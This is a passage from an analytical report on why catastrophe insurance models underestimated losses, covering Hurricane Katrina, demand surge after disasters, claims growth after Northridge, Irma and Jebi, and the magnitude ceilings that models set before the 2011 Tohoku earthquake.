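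The next step is to subtract private insurers' share of the water damage. Lalonde's slide lists total flood and surge damage as 43.9 in a column headed "USD Millions", which must mean billions. Its rows add up to 44.2 because the Florida row shows 0.3. AIR Worldwide (2005) gave Florida's surge damage as $32 million, or 0.03, which brings the sum into line with the printed total. Subtracting private insurers' assumed 10% share, $4.4 billion, leaves about $21.8 billion for wind alone. Kneuer had independently judged that the onshore wind damage was similar to Andrew's, or about $22 billion in 2005 dollars.

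| What the modelled loss includes | Amount | Ratio to PCS, early 2006 ($38.1bn) | Ratio to final settled loss ($41.1bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind only | $21.8bn | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| Wind and 10% of water damage | $26.2bn | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| Wind, water and 30% demand surge | $34.0bn | 1.12 | 1.21 |

Without the adjustments, the final ratio would have been about 1.89 instead of 1.21. The 1.89 is the product of 1.20 for water, 1.30 for demand surge, and 1.21 for everything AIR still missed. This assumes AIR applied the demand surge equally to wind and water damage. If AIR applied it only to wind damage, the wind-only loss would be $22.8 billion and the ratio 1.80.

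Because ratios multiply, this method works for any disaster in which the modeller has published the allowances. The allowances are assumptions, so the split is only as accurate as they are. Lorsolo and Ramanathan found that wage indices in Louisiana and Mississippi rose less than one would expect after such a large loss, so part of the 30% may have compensated for other errors.

The 10% share matters even more. If private insurers actually paid 22% of the water damage, that would explain AIR's remaining shortfall without any error in wind, buildings or property values. The required share is a plausible 19% for Louisiana, but 62% for Mississippi, because AIR estimated surge damage there at only $4.4 billion. Private insurers are unlikely to have paid that much of a loss most of their home policies excluded, so AIR probably also underestimated Mississippi's surge damage, its property values,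 or both.

The right ratio for a baseline depends on the baseline's purpose. AIR published its $26.1 billion estimate six days before the first PCS figure, so the ratio of 1.57 measures the error in an estimate made without knowledge of the claims total. The ratio of 1.21 measures the error in an estimate that Lalonde presented when PCS totals had been public for seven months. The landfall figures, with ratios of 2.2 or more, are the ones to use for judging how wrong a first estimate can be.

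### A Category 5 surge from a Category 3 storm

The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into categories by wind speed, and versions in use in 2005 also gave a typical surge height for each category. *Storm Surge, Katrina and Super Cats* (Ellingson, 2007), a presentation by an RMS employee, lists 9 to 12 feet for Category 3 and more than 18 feet for Category 5. Katrina was a Category 3 storm at landfall, with winds of 125 miles an hour, and its surge reached nearly 30 feet on parts of the Mississippi coast.

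Wind speed at landfall is a poor guide to surge because surge also depends on the storm's size and its earlier strength. A wide storm pushes water over a much longer stretch of sea than a narrow one with the same peak wind, and Katrina's hurricane-force winds extended up to 125 miles from its centre. Katrina had also been a Category 5 storm the day before, with winds approaching 175 miles an hour, and the water it had already set moving towards the coast subsided more slowly than the winds weakened. The shallow sea floor off Mississippi and Louisiana then forced the water upwards, and the shape of the coastline channelled it.

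Katrina's storm surge did far more damage than the models had assumed for a Category 3 hurricane, Clark told Naik (2025) in *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers*. The models of 2005 also covered little of the flooding further inland. Jayanta Guin, AIR's research head, said in Insurance Journal's *How Did Catastrophe Models Weather Katrina?* (2005) that AIR's program included storm surge but left out inland flooding because most insurers did not cover it.

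Residents made a similar mistake by treating Hurricane Camille, which had struck the same coast in 1969 as a Category 5 storm, as the worst case. According to Ellingson, 235 people drowned in Mississippi during Katrina, and some had stayed in houses outside any official flood zone. Insurers had taken similar false reassurance from Hugo before Andrew.

The size of the wind error is hard to judge because AIR had the wrong category for the storm. In September 2005, and still in Lalonde's slides the following May, AIR described Katrina as a Category 4 storm at landfall, with winds of 145 miles an hour. Meteorologists later settled on 125. They had revised Andrew's strength upwards, which helped to excuse a low estimate, but Katrina's downward revision makes AIR's low estimate harder to excuse. If AIR ran its model with the higher wind speed, the extra wind damage offset part of the shortfall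 elsewhere, and the true error in the rest of the calculation was larger than 1.21.

### Levees that modellers treated as sound

Much of New Orleans lies below the level of the surrounding water, behind levees (earth banks) and concrete floodwalls. Katrina's surge raised Lake Pontchartrain, north of the city, and filled the canals that run into it. Water poured over many levees and broke through in more than 50 places. Power cuts stopped the drainage pumps, so some districts stayed flooded for weeks.

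Before the storm, modellers had overestimated how much protection the levees would provide. Clark wrote in Carrier Management in 2015 that the surge models had not addressed breaches around New Orleans. A model that assumes levees will hold predicts no damage from water below their tops. Floodwalls on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals gave way before the surge reached their tops, so such a model would have shown no water coming through them, even with a perfect surge forecast and the exact height of every wall.

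Several teams of engineers investigated the levee breaches. The Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for the defences, convened a task force of government, university and private specialists. The Corps published the task force's final overview as *Performance Evaluation of the New Orleans and Southeast Louisiana Hurricane Protection System* (2009). *New Orleans Levee Systems* (2006), by the separate Independent Levee Investigation Team, called the breaches the most costly catastrophic failure of an engineered system in history.

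*Major levee failure investigations after Hurricane Katrina*, by the campaign group Levees.org, summarises a 2015 paper in which J. David Rogers and three colleagues withdrew some of the independent team's conclusions. They blamed the failures mainly on the Corps, which had misread the results of its own load test in the 1980s. If that is right, the people responsible for the walls overestimated their strength, and no modeller in 2004 could have learned the true strength from official documents.

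But even without knowing about the load test, a modeller had reason to allow for the walls failing. New Orleans had flooded in 1915, 1947 and 1965. Ellingson's measurements also show that the ground at various points in the area sank by 0.3 to 1 foot from 1991 to 2004, which could have lowered the walls. AIR's later hurricane model gives each levee a chance of failing at water levels below and above its design standard.

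Lorsolo and Ramanathan used that later model to estimate how much the levees matter. They simulated a storm with Katrina's size, strength and track striking the property that existed in 2014, behind the new $14.5 billion defences. Insured losses were $59 billion if the defences failed, 28% more than the $46 billion if they held. In Lalonde's 2006 table, the flooding of New Orleans adds only about 9% to the insured loss, with demand surge included.

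Most of the difference comes from the share of water damage that insurers pay. Lalonde assumed 10%. In the later simulation, levee failure added $34 billion of damage and $13 billion of insured loss, so insurers paid 38% of the extra damage. The simulation uses different property and AIR's default settings for surge claims, so it cannot establish what insurers paid in 2005, but it suggests that 10% was low. This fits the 22% needed to close the gap.

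### Flood or wind

Standard home and business policies covered wind damage but excluded flood damage. Homeowners could buy flood cover up to fixed limits from the federal programme, and owners of expensive houses and commercial buildings could buy more from private insurers. The United Nations climate panel reported that 34,000 to 35,000 of the flooded homes had no flood insurance (IPCC, 2007). Many of these homes were outside any designated flood zone. For owners without flood insurance, any payout depended on whether wind or flood had caused the damage.

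It was often impossible to establish whether wind or water had caused the damage. The eye passed New Orleans on the morning of 29 August, and the levees broke before anyone could inspect the wind damage. On the Mississippi coast, the surge often swept away the whole building, along with any evidence of earlier wind damage. Insurers normally treated surge as flood, but Collins (2005), in *Hurricane Katrina*, a presentation for the consultants Towers Perrin, observed that they traditionally resolved ambiguity in favour of the policyholder. RMS staff reported that political pressure also led private insurers to pay for flood damage they normally excluded.

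By August 2007 policyholders had filed more than 1,000 lawsuits in federal court in Louisiana, of which 537 were still open, and a state mediation scheme in Mississippi had settled 3,034 of 3,687 cases. These figures come from the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, which also estimated that policyholders had formally disputed fewer than 2% of home insurance claims in the two states (Claims Journal, *Katrina at Two Years*, 2007).

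Formal disputes over homes probably explain little of the modelling error. Insurers settled about 1.04 million home claims in Louisiana and Mississippi, for an average of roughly $15,600. If owners disputed 2% of them and each dispute added $100,000, more than six times the average payment, the extra cost would be $2.1 billion, or 5% of the settled loss. Claims that insurers settled generously without a dispute could have added more, but no one counted them.

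Commercial policies are a more likely source of insured water damage. Kneuer pointed out that many of them covered flood, usually with a lower limit than for wind, and that policies on cars, cargo and contractors' equipment also covered it. The assumption that flood is excluded is therefore roughly right for houses but not for commercial properties such as hotels. To estimate the insured share of water damage, a modeller needs to know the terms of each type of policy. In 2005 that meant reading the contracts, because the exposure data often did not describe them.

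### Casino barges and other errors in the exposure data

Commercial property made up most of the loss. Collins estimated commercial losses at $19.7 billion to $25.3 billion, including $6 billion to $9 billion for business interruption, compared with $15.2 billion to $19.3 billion for homes, private cars and boats. The largest losses included those at the Superdome stadium and the casino "boats" of the Mississippi coast.

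The casinos floated on moored barges, and insurers had often entered them in the exposure data as ordinary buildings, according to Guin in Business Insurance's *Historic storm helped improve, promote catastrophe models*. A catastrophe model chooses the damage function by building type. Suppose an insurer lists a $50 million barge as a $50 million concrete hotel, and the model calculates 10% damage to a hotel at the storm's wind speed and water depth. The modelled loss is $5 million, but if the surge tears the barge from its moorings and wrecks it, the actual loss is $50 million.

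Undervaluation was harder to notice and much more common. Lalonde reported that AIR had compared its clients' records with engineering estimates of rebuilding costs and found nine out of ten commercial properties listed below the estimate. More than half of the insurers that AIR examined lacked information on construction or use for over a third of their policies. Some had entered a policy covering many sites under one address. A modelled loss is proportional to the listed value before the deductible, so a building listed at 60% of its rebuilding cost produces a modelled loss 40% too low, however good the program is. The deductible then makes the shortfall slightly larger.

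The modelling firms' main defence was that insurers had entered poor data. In March 2006 the heads of both RMS and AIR told the industry that its problem was "garbage in, garbage out", according to Insurance Journal (2006). An executive at Swiss Re said that local insurers using the models had often been wrong by a factor of two or three in the 2004 hurricane season, typically because of poor data or losses that the models left out. State Farm's experience is consistent with the poor-data explanation. One of its executives later told ProgramBusiness that the models did well for its business, and the houses it insures are easier to describe than hotels or refineries.

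But bad client data can explain only the errors of individual insurers. AIR and RMS estimated the loss for the whole industry from their own databases of insured property, not from their clients' files, and AIR has described doing this for the New Orleans flood. If those databases also undervalued commercial property, the error was the modellers' own. If AIR's figures for homes and cars were right, an average undervaluation of about 30% across commercial property would account for the remaining factor of 1.21. A larger share of the water damage falling on private insurers would explain it equally well, and the published totals are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

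The models also missed losses at businesses with little physical damage. According to Verisk's staff recollections of the storm, AIR staff were puzzled by large interruption claims from such hotels, telephoned them, and found that many had stayed closed because the whole region had shut down. Verisk also says there that AIR's flood work came within 5% of the eventual PCS estimate. That is true only if AIR's $34.0 billion estimate, which includes demand surge, is compared with the first PCS figure of $34.4 billion. AIR's estimate was 17% below the final settled loss.

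Commercial property data remained poor for a long time. In 2025 Clark told Naik that it was "astounding how poor the quality is", and that insurers and their clients have a reason not to improve it, because higher property values would raise modelled losses and probably premiums.

### Whether the curves had room for Katrina

Independent figures from Collins support Lalonde's point that AIR's national curve already included losses as large as Katrina's. In Collins's list of past hurricanes at 2005 property values, only one storm since 1900 would have cost more than Katrina's $41.1 billion, a 1926 Florida hurricane at $65.3 billion. Two losses at least as large as Katrina's in 106 seasons is about one every 50 years, though two events give only a rough estimate. Collins likewise put Katrina at "perhaps" a 50-year loss when all types of disaster are counted.

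That defence does not apply to the Gulf Coast. The most expensive earlier Louisiana storm on Collins's list is Betsy, in 1965, which would have cost $14.5 billion at 2005 values. Insurers paid $25.4 billion in Louisiana alone after Katrina. Clark told ProgramBusiness that many companies felt let down by the models because the models "had not indicated that a storm like Katrina was possible". She called their criticism "partly justified", saying that loss estimates in the Gulf region had been too low, most notably for certain types of construction.

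Clark was running AIR in 2006, when she blamed the data. She made this concession after leaving to start a rival firm, which gives her a reason to find fault with older models. Still, she knew the AIR model well, and her admission points specifically to the damage functions. Differences in building codes support her account. Florida had strict codes, while Mississippi had no statewide code and Louisiana had adopted a modern commercial code only in 2004. Lorsolo and Ramanathan report that newer buildings in those two states did worse than their Florida counterparts. Damage functions fitted mainly to Florida claims would have been too optimistic there, although no source reports how far AIR relied on Florida data.

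Clark also blamed the way insurers used the curves. Most watched a single figure, the probable maximum loss, which is the loss at a chosen return period such as 100 years. Suppose an insurer's 100-year loss from a single storm is $500 million, all from hurricanes in Florida. It could insure so much property on the Gulf Coast that a storm with a 1% chance of hitting there each year would cost it $450 million. Its 100-year loss would stay at $500 million, because no Gulf storm would cost more than that, but its yearly chance of losing at least $450 million would roughly double. Clark wrote that relying on this one number led insurers to overlook concentrations of property in places that did not affect it.

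## Why claims keep growing after a disaster: demand surge and late claims

AIR added 30% to its Katrina estimate to allow for demand surge, yet the PCS total rose by almost a fifth in the two years after the first survey. Modellers try to account for the rise in repair prices, but they mostly leave out the damage, disputes and lawsuits that insurers keep learning about for years. Comparing a model with "the actual loss" therefore requires knowing how long after the disaster that loss was estimated.

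### From a shortage of roofers to a larger claim

A severe hurricane damages more roofs in a day than local roofers can mend in a year, so owners bid against each other and wages rise. Hurricane Charley hit Lee County, Florida, in August 2004. According to AIR Worldwide's *AIR Demand Surge Function* (2020), roofing labour there cost $50.74 an hour in the third quarter of that year and $72.05 in the fourth, a rise of 42%, while the national average rose 6%. AIR attributes the difference mainly to Charley.

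The effect on a whole claim is smaller. AIR's typical damaged home in the county needed $5,713 of repairs, including $1,180 for the roof covering. Labour is 71% of the cost of a roof covering, or $838. A 36% rise in that labour cost adds about $300, so roofers' higher charges alone raised the bill by about 5%. Carpenters and drywall installers also charged more, which raised it further.

Workers from other regions would normally bring wages down, but they are slow to arrive and expensive to house. In 2004, builders from elsewhere had few places to stay because homeowners who had lost their houses were competing for the same temporary lodgings, according to AIR Worldwide's *Why There Was No Demand Surge after Hurricane Matthew* (2016). Those who did come often received a daily allowance on top of their wages. Materials are easier to move, and competition between suppliers helps keep prices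 down.

Contractors also raise their margins. *Demand Surge Following Earthquakes* (Olsen 2012) reports a structural engineer's account that some contractors bid perhaps twice what they would have in a competitive market after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles. If the owner refused, the engineer said, they had plenty of other work.

Repair delays also increase claims. Lalonde listed damaged roads, slow building permits and a shortage of inspectors among the causes of delay, and noted that a building waiting for repair stays exposed to the weather, so a leaking roof can ruin a ceiling that the storm left intact. Meanwhile, the insurer keeps paying for a family's rented flat or a shop's lost income. AIR estimated that these time-related payments were 21% higher than normal after the 2004 hurricanes and 63% higher after Katrina.

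Claims adjusters, the people who inspect damage and decide what the insurer owes, are scarce too. *Catastrophe Models* (Lynch, 2019) reports that New Zealand's state insurer, the Earthquake Commission, went from 49 claims staff to 1,000 in a month after the Christchurch earthquakes. After Northridge, insurers sent in adjusters from parts of the country that rarely have earthquakes, and some of them may not have known how to assess the damage. Lalonde counted overpayments by overworked adjusters as a separate source of extra loss, along with generous payments meant to avoid bad press.

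### The loading on the modelled loss

Most models represent all this by multiplying the damage to each property by a single factor, which depends on the industry's total loss from the event. According to Olsen, the factors in commercial models typically run from 1.0 to 1.6.

AIR's curve starts at an industry loss of $5 billion. Below that, the factor is 1 because AIR assumes that local workers and materials are sufficient. Just above it, the factor rises steeply because it may not yet be worth bringing in labour from far away. For larger losses, it rises more slowly as higher wages attract workers, and eventually levels off. AIR gives one point on the curve, a repeat of Northridge, which would cause $49 billion of insurable loss today, with a loading of about 21%.

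Suppose the loading is 10% for a $20 billion event and 25% for a $100 billion event. These percentages are invented, but they fit the shape of the curve.

| Modelled loss before demand surge | Loading | Added cost | Loss with demand surge | Ratio if the model omits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | 10% | $2bn | $22bn | 1.10 |
| $100bn | 25% | $25bn | $125bn | 1.25 |

The larger event does five times as much damage but adds more than twelve times as much demand surge. A correction derived from mid-sized storms will therefore be too small for the storms that threaten insurers' solvency.

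Demand surge can raise the insurer's payment on a single claim by a larger percentage than the surge loading, because the usual method applies the loading before subtracting the deductible. For the Florida house in the first worked example, with $20,750 of damage and a $4,150 deductible, a 20% surge raises the damage to $24,900 and the insurer's payment from $16,600 to $20,750, or 25%. Policy limits restrict the increase, typically by capping the payment for rebuilding at 25% to 50% above the insured value.

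Repairs after successive storms draw on the same workers, so AIR adds the storms' losses together before reading the curve. It divides the United States into 12 regions and counts a neighbouring event in full if it falls within 30 days, at 75% from 30 to 60 days, at 50% up to 120 days and at 25% up to 180 days. Two $6 billion storms that hit the same region 40 days apart would count as $10.5 billion. Florida had four hurricanes within 45 days in 2004, each costing around $6 billion. Each alone would barely have crossed AIR's threshold, but together they exceeded $20 billion. A ratio calculated for just one of those storms therefore partly reflects the effect of the others.

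Florida's publicly owned model, described in Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model (2023), uses a formula for each storm's effect on building repairs:

surge factor = c + p₁ × ln(statewide loss) + p₂

The terms c and p₁ are constants (except in Monroe County), p₂ varies by region, and the statewide loss excludes surge. Because the factor depends on the logarithm of the loss, each doubling of the loss adds the same amount to the factor. If going from $10 billion to $20 billion adds four percentage points, going from $20 billion to $40 billion adds four more. The curve flattens as losses grow but, unlike AIR's, never levels off.

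The modellers fitted the formula to ten observations, each a region hit by a storm between 1992 and 2007. They measured demand surge as the gap between a construction cost index and its projected path without the storm. No severe storm had struck Monroe County in those years, so they chose a higher loading there by judgement, reasoning that a storm could cut the only highway through the Keys.

The AIR model applies no demand surge to furniture and other contents, while the Florida model applies 30% of the building's surge. In both models, living expenses rise faster than building costs. In the Florida model, a 20% surge in building costs comes with surges of 6% for contents and 30% for living expenses. The Florida Commission's standards require hurricane models to include demand surge but allow such differences.

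### What researchers have measured

Published figures for demand surge vary widely, partly because people have measured different things.

| Event | What the figure describes | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Charleston earthquake, 1886 | Union bricklayers' daily wage | 67% |
| Newcastle earthquake, Australia, 1989 | Rebuilding costs | 35% |
| Northridge earthquake, 1994 | Insurers' cost of settling claims | 20% |
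| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Modellers' estimates of surge | 10%–40% |
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Effect on prices | 2% |
| Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | Repair costs in Texas, including 3% national inflation | 4% |
| Hurricane Irma, 2017 | Repair costs in Florida, including 3% national inflation | 5% |

Olsen collected the first four figures. The Sandy figure comes from Claims Journal (2013), which reported a PCS loss estimate of $18.75 billion and described building suppliers sending truckloads of drywall and flooring towards the coast as the storm hit. The 2017 figures come from AIR Worldwide's *Insights into Economic Demand Surge After Hurricanes Harvey and Irma* (2020). Excluding national inflation, Harvey added about one percentage point and Irma about two.

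The three most recent events in the table have much lower figures than the earlier ones, even though Sandy was a large storm, so the size of the loss is clearly not the only thing that matters. AIR's explanation is that Florida's builders were already fully employed in 2004 because of the housing boom, and that developers did not pause new construction to free workers for repairs. The governor had to let in out-of-state contractors to finish the work before the next hurricane season. In 2017 builders had spare capacity, and the worst damage from Harvey was close to Houston, where Texas has the most construction workers.

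Wages explain more of the surge than materials do, at least locally. *On the contribution of reconstruction labor wages and material prices to demand surge* (Olsen and Porter, 2011) compared repair costs each July with those the following January in 52 cities on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts over nine hurricane seasons. Labour costs rose with wind speed and with the number of storms that passed nearby, while material costs hardly changed with either. The storm variables and cost changes earlier in the year together explained about half of the variation.

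A rise in a price index after a disaster may not be demand surge. In their data, repair costs rose or fell by as much as 20% in cities that had no storm or only weak winds. An increase as large as the 20% surge that insurers reported after Northridge can therefore occur without a disaster. Olsen notes that a disaster may draw attention to a rise that was already under way.

German researchers got a better fit with a larger sample. The statistical model in *Insured Loss Inflation* (Hibbeln, Gürtler and Döhrmann, 2017) covers 192 US events and explains more than 75% of the variance in surge. *An econometric analysis of the demand surge effect* (Döhrmann, Gürtler and Hibbeln, 2013) found that surge rises with the total amount of repair work and with other recent catastrophes in the same region, and falls where the construction industry has more capacity. Modellers may not be able to predict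 the next surge as accurately as the 75% suggests, because forecasting new events is harder than explaining past ones.

In their 2013 paper, a rise in builders' wages before a very severe catastrophe reduced the surge, perhaps because prices had less room left to grow. This seems to contradict the story of Florida's boom, but AIR found that Florida's labour costs rose only a little in the year before the 2004 season, even though its builders were busy. The two findings are compatible if surge is worst where workers are fully employed but their wages have not yet caught up.

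Researchers disagree more sharply about materials. *Disasters as Mega-Disruptions to Construction Supply Chains* reports that the 2017 and 2018 hurricanes raised both wages and material prices in the places they hit, whereas AIR found that material prices in Texas and Florida had moved with the national average. Subtracting the national average may explain part of the difference. If large retailers spread a local shortage across the country, as AIR suspects, the disaster also raises the national average, and subtracting that average removes the effect being measured.

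Olsen and Porter (2011) reviewed past disasters in *What We Know about Demand Surge* and concluded that there was no standard definition of demand surge and no generally accepted theory for predicting it. AIR compared its demand surge curve with data from only a handful of events and found a reasonable fit. However, its data point for Katrina left out Louisiana, which had more than 60% of the settled loss, because slow rebuilding had kept wages there from spiking.

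Changing the curve has a fairly small effect on modelled losses. When AIR raised its building curve by a quarter, the 100-year loss rose by 4.8% and the average annual loss by 2.7%. Leaving out surge would usually produce a ratio of 1.1 to 1.3, and 1.5 at the top of the reported range, so it cannot by itself explain a ratio of 2 or more.

### Demand surge in current models

Verisk estimates in its 2026 report that demand surge adds $15.7 billion, or 10%, to the global average annual loss. For US tropical cyclones, it adds 13% to the average annual loss and could add 23% to the cost of a 100-year event. For US winter storms and inland floods, it adds only about 2% because most of those events are too small to strain the building trade.

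The older AIR method covered the United States in detail but offered little for other countries. As late as 2020, AIR told clients modelling those countries that they could apply the US curve or write their own. AIR Worldwide's *Demand Surge Perspective on European Extratropical Cyclones* (2021) explains why a curve from one country can mislead in another. If wages rise 16% and materials add 3% to the total cost, the total rises 15% in a country where labour is 75% of building costs, but only 7% where labour is 25%.

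Verisk has since introduced a demand surge method that varies by country and considers all of a year's events together (*Enhanced demand surge*). Users can adjust it for the state of the economy, government intervention, damaged infrastructure, or pressure to settle claims. This is more realistic, but it also gives users more ways to reach the answer they prefer. A modelled loss used as a baseline should therefore be reported with the surge setting that produced it.

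Adding a loading for demand surge may also count some of the surge twice, because the model may already include part of it from past claims. Lalonde said that AIR checks its damage functions against insurers' claims, which do not always separate extra costs such as debris removal, padding and fraud from the damage itself. He still thought it reasonable to add explicit factors for very large disasters.

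### Northridge, Irma and Jebi

More expensive labour raises the cost of repairing known damage. Totals also grow because insurers learn of more damage or agree to pay for more of it. The 2021 AIR paper separates economic demand surge from moral hazard, which includes unnecessary or exaggerated work, and from government intervention. AIR proposes to measure demand surge from price data and attribute any remaining gap between expected and actual claims to the other two. That works only if the model's expected damage was right. Otherwise the gap also includes model errors, and a modeller could mistake a flawed damage function for fraud.

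Northridge is the most extreme case of growth. The earthquake struck on 17 January 1994 on an unmapped fault, so no catalogue could have contained that exact rupture. Lynch points out that the faults that broke at Christchurch were also unknown. PCS first estimated the Northridge loss at about $2.5 billion, but the settled loss was $12.5 billion, about five times as much. The 20% demand surge that insurers reported accounts for a factor of 1.2, which leaves a factor of about 4.2 for everything else.

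Much of the rest was damage that was not visible at first. Engineers found cracked welds in steel-framed buildings that looked sound from the street, and homeowners discovered damaged foundations and chimneys months later. In 2000 California passed a law that gave many policyholders another year to sue over Northridge claims that had expired.

Claims don't grow this way after every disaster. Lynch gives early and final estimates for Hurricanes Hugo and Andrew, and the growth differs greatly between the two.

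| Event | Early claims estimate | Later figure | Later divided by early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Hugo, 1989 | $3.9bn | $4.2bn | 1.1 |
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | $7.3bn | $15.5bn | 2.1 |
| Northridge earthquake, 1994 | $2.5bn | $12.5bn | 5.0 |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | $34.4bn | $41.1bn | 1.2 |

Four famous events cannot give a typical growth rate, but Northridge shows how far too low a first survey of insurers can be.

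Claims from Hurricane Irma, which struck Florida in September 2017, grew for different reasons. RMS estimated within days that insurers would pay $35 billion to $55 billion for wind, storm surge and inland flooding, and *After the storms* (Lloyd's, 2018) still used that range. Measured demand surge was only about two percentage points above national inflation, so building costs explain little of the later growth. AIR instead pointed to assignment of benefits, in which a policyholder signs the claim over to a contractor. Partial damage to a roof could then become a claim for a whole new roof.

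Lloyd's warned that adjusters were changing employers in the rush of work, which delayed settlements and raised costs. When Hurricane Irma struck, Florida law gave policyholders three years from landfall to report a hurricane claim, so an Irma total from before September 2020 could omit later claims. Florida's state-run reinsurance fund repeatedly raised its estimate of Irma losses.

This growth does not show that the RMS estimate was too low. If an early estimate is too high, rising claims also bring the ratio closer to 1. A fair test would compare the RMS range with a later total that covers the same water damage and territory, and a count of Florida wind claims covers neither.

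Typhoon Jebi hit the Osaka area in September 2018. Modellers' first estimates of insured losses ran from a little over $2 billion to about $5.5 billion. Japan's main insurance association later recorded roughly 1.07 trillion yen of claims, or nearly $10 billion, excluding the cooperatives that insure many rural homes. That is about 1.8 times the highest early estimate. An earthquake had damaged roofs around Osaka that June, and another typhoon followed within weeks of Jebi, so repairers had a backlog. AIR's rule for adding together neighbouring events would capture some of that, but AIR had not yet released a demand surge curve for Japan.

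### Dating the settled loss

A baseline should state the date of every settled loss beside the amount. If a model had estimated $5 billion for Northridge, the ratio of reported to modeled loss would be 0.5 using PCS's first figure, and the estimate would look twice as high as it should be. Using the settled loss, the ratio would be 2.5, and the estimate would look far too low. Katrina's ratios also rose as its reported losses grew, though much less.

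The simplest remedy is to compare loss totals at the same time after each event, such as three years, and to mark totals for more recent events as provisional. Three years would cover the reporting period for Irma, but not the reopened claims from Northridge. A closed PCS file is a useful sign that a total is final, but not proof, because lawsuits can continue after PCS closes the file. Totals also occasionally fall, when insurers have set aside more than they need.

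Unless the baseline compares events at the same age, it will also suggest that models are improving when they are not. Suppose claims typically grow by 10% between the first and third year, and final losses are 1.2 times the modeled losses in every decade. Old events will show a ratio of 1.2, but a disaster from last year will show only 1.09. The Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, for example, are still too recent to compare with older events. Verisk wrote in 2026 that their final cost would emerge as insurers settled the remaining claims, and that demand surge would add to it.

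## The Tohoku earthquake, 2011: excluded magnitudes, an unmodelled tsunami and supplier losses

The Tohoku earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Honshu, Japan's main island, on the afternoon of 11 March 2011. Strong shaking lasted more than five minutes in many areas, and the first tsunami waves reached the coast within 10 to 40 minutes. A year later the police had confirmed more than 15,800 deaths, and about 3,100 people were still missing. *Natural catastrophes and man-made disasters in 2011* (Bevere, Enz and colleagues, 2012) put the insured loss at $35 billion, the highest on record for an earthquake, and total damage at $210 billion or more.

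The magnitude 9.0 earthquake was larger than any the commercial models allowed on that stretch of fault, and the models left out tsunamis. Yet within a month two of the three main modelling firms had estimated the insured loss to within about 20%, when the figures are compared on the same basis. A user could have found both exclusions before the disaster, whereas the size of an ordinary modelling error becomes clear only from claims.

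### The largest earthquake each model allowed

An earthquake model divides a fault into sources and gives each one a largest possible magnitude. The model's simulated catalogue contains no larger earthquake from that source, however many years it covers. A good first step in checking what a model rules out is therefore to ask for these maximums.

The Tohoku earthquake happened on the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under northern Japan. RMS's *Estimating Insured Losses from the 2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* (2011) gave the previous maximum for this section as magnitude 8.3. Maiclaire Bolton of EQECAT said in Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Aftershocks and the lessons learned* (2013) that the maximum was 8.4 in the national hazard maps and 8.75 in EQECAT's model. AIR's model did not allow for a magnitude 9.0 earthquake either, according to PropertyCasualty360.

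The gaps look small because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. The energy that an earthquake releases grows as follows:

energy ratio = 10^(1.5 × difference in magnitude)

| Ceiling | Largest magnitude | Gap to 9.0 | Energy of a 9.0 relative to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS | 8.3 | 0.7 | 11 times |
| National hazard maps | 8.4 | 0.6 | 8 times |
| EQECAT | 8.75 | 0.25 | 2.4 times |

An earthquake that releases eleven times the energy does not cause eleven times the damage, because much of the extra energy comes from a longer break in the fault, which shakes a wider area for longer. Tabucchi and Grossi report that the shaking was stronger than expected within 100 km of the rupture but weaker than expected beyond that. The difference in magnitude had more effect on the tsunami, because a tsunami's height depends on how far the sea floor moves, and the fault slipped by 30 to 40 metres.

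A second check is to compare the ceiling with earthquakes on similar faults elsewhere. *The Great Tohoku Earthquake* (Nishihara, Nii and Tomihari, 2011) lists five earthquakes since 1900 that reached magnitude 9.0, including Tohoku, which is one every 22 years on average. An EQECAT geologist put the chance of a magnitude 9.0 somewhere in the world at 4.6% a year. All five earthquakes happened where one plate dives beneath another, as the Pacific plate does off Tohoku. A ceiling of 8.3 or 8.4 therefore required a good reason to think that this trench was different.

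### Why seismologists accepted a ceiling

The main reason was the historical record, which goes back about 450 years on the Japan Trench and contains no earthquake as large as Tohoku's. Guin said that the government body behind the hazard maps had relied "mostly—if not exclusively" on such data to decide where the fault divides into segments, how large and frequent each segment's earthquakes are, and whether segments can break together.

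But 450 years is a short time for an event this rare. Historical documents and layers of sediment show that an earthquake in the year 869 sent a tsunami of about the same size over the same coast. If such earthquakes come every 1,100 years on average, a 450-year record has a 66% chance of containing none, compared with 100% if they were impossible. The empty record should therefore have raised the odds that they were impossible by a factor of only about 1.5.

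Plate movement gave a reason for doubt. Nishihara and colleagues put the Pacific plate's speed at 8.5 cm a year, or 38 metres over the 450 years. If the recorded earthquakes account for only part of that movement, the rest either happened as slow creep, which causes no earthquakes, or is stored as strain that builds until the fault breaks. Guin said that a region which looks weakly locked from the historical record alone may be strongly locked. A fully locked fault, which does not creep, would take 350 to 470 years to store the 30 to 40 metres of slip that occurred in 2011.

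The assumption that segments break separately also kept the maximum magnitude low. The energy released depends on the area that breaks multiplied by the distance it slips, so restricting which segments can break together limits the magnitude. RMS described the 2011 rupture as a cascade through several neighbouring sources that had previously produced only separate, smaller earthquakes. According to Nishihara and colleagues, the government had predicted a combination of only two sources, and six broke. If the sources were of similar size, the area that broke was three times as large as expected. An eightfold gap in energy would then also require more than twice the expected slip.

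Seismologists knew about the 869 tsunami but gave it little weight. RMS noted that research published in 2007 had identified a major earthquake in 869, possibly of magnitude 9, and that the national maps did not yet include it. The evidence resembles Liu's layers of beach sand in Florida, which also pointed to events that the written record was too short to include.

Modellers disagreed about how far the maps were at fault. Guin criticised their makers for relying on history and neglecting what the physics of the fault allowed. Bolton called the maps a robust assessment that had not gone far enough, and she doubted that any technique would have predicted the earthquake. "Nobody in the scientific community believed that this would happen," she said. That defence goes too far, because the 2007 research was already in print and EQECAT had itself set a ceiling above the official one. A hazard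 map gives probabilities, so a single earthquake that it rated as unlikely cannot refute it, but an earthquake above its ceiling can, because the map gave that earthquake a probability of zero.

Relying on the official maps also made the models less independent of each other. Bolton said that EQECAT based its hazard on those maps, with some changes. An insurer that buys a second model to check the first learns little about the maximum magnitude if both modellers started from the same map.

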